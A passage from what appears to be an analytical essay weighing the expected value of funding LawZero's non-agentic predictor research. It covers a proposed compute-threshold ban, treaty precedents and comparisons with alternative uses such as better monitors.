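The temporary pause could also apply to LawZero's work. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^23 operations, which is below the limit, so LawZero could continue its small experiments. A full-size predictor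 that cost billions of dollars to train would almost certainly exceed the limit.

If half of all likely restrictions also barred the predictor, the research would be worthless in those futures. R in the middle case would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, and the share of total value that would be lost if restriction were impossible would fall from 36% to 19%. However, the new department could approve individual systems, and LawZero would have a better case for approval than a company with an ordinary agent. A law passed in a hurry after a disaster is probably the least likely to make such distinctions.

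### A working alternative could make restriction more likely

The formula so far treats p as fixed, but a working alternative to agents might raise p by making them easier to give up, as Bengio and colleagues hoped in 2025.

There are precedents for offering something in return for a restriction. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also mentions the Montreal Protocol, which banned the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, so people kept their fridges.

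Scientist AI would be a much less complete replacement, because it can't do the work for people. It also wouldn't remove the other obstacles to a treaty, including distrust between the two countries and the difficulty of verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that the political will doesn't exist. A good predictor might increase political will slightly.

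Even a slight increase in p could matter more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose the research raised p from 10% to 11%, and restriction was worth $500 billion to the world, not counting the predictor's greater usefulness. The extra percentage point would add $5 billion from restriction itself and $0.17 billion from the predictor's greater usefulness, raising the total from $4.7 billion to about $9.9 billion. If restriction were impossible, 70% of that total would be lost.

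Someone who thinks restriction would do more harm than good should subtract this effect instead. If restriction cost the world $500 billion in lost medicines and other benefits, the same percentage point would make the total slightly negative. So people who agree about how well the predictor works could still disagree about whether anyone should fund it.

### What else the money could do

A funder also has to compare the research with the best other use of the money. LawZero has received or been promised about US$235 million. In the middle case, the research returns about $20 for each of those dollars, or about $13 if restriction is impossible. If the best alternative, perhaps better ordinary monitors, returns $15 per dollar whether or not restriction is possible, non-agentic AI research is the better choice only because restriction might come, even though most of its value doesn't depend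 on restriction.

In this example, non-agentic AI is the better investment if p is above about 3%, so the funder doesn't need much confidence in restriction. If the alternative returned $10 per dollar, non-agentic AI would be better even with no chance of restriction. If it returned $25, p would have to be above about 17%.

These averages overstate the research's value if its benefits require a full-size predictor. If getting those benefits took another $3 billion, U would be worth less than $1 for each dollar spent. An extra dollar from a new donor may also achieve much less than the average, now that two governments are paying for most of the work.

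Canada and Germany hope to gain technological sovereignty, and this benefit belongs in U because it doesn't depend on restricting agents. But a Canadian or German company that built ordinary agents could also provide it, so only the improvement over such a company would count as added value.

The best alternative depends on what the funder expects. A funder who expects governments to restrict agents could pay for the verification technology that the Harrises say is missing, which might make a restriction both possible and useful. If the funder expects no restriction, better monitors or independent tests of the agents people already use are other options.

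Either funder could pay for the comparison between LawZero's training method and ordinary monitors before choosing. Suppose a funder who rules out restriction thinks the guardrail's added value is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. In the middle case, U would be $1.8 billion or $9 billion, an average of $5.4 billion, while the alternative, at $15 per dollar, would return about $3.5 billion. Without more information, the funder should choose non-agentic AI. If an experiment revealed the true figure first, the funder could switch to the alternative after a result of 2%, raising the average return to about $6.3 billion. On these invented figures, the experiment would be worth up to about $900 million, minus any loss from the delay.
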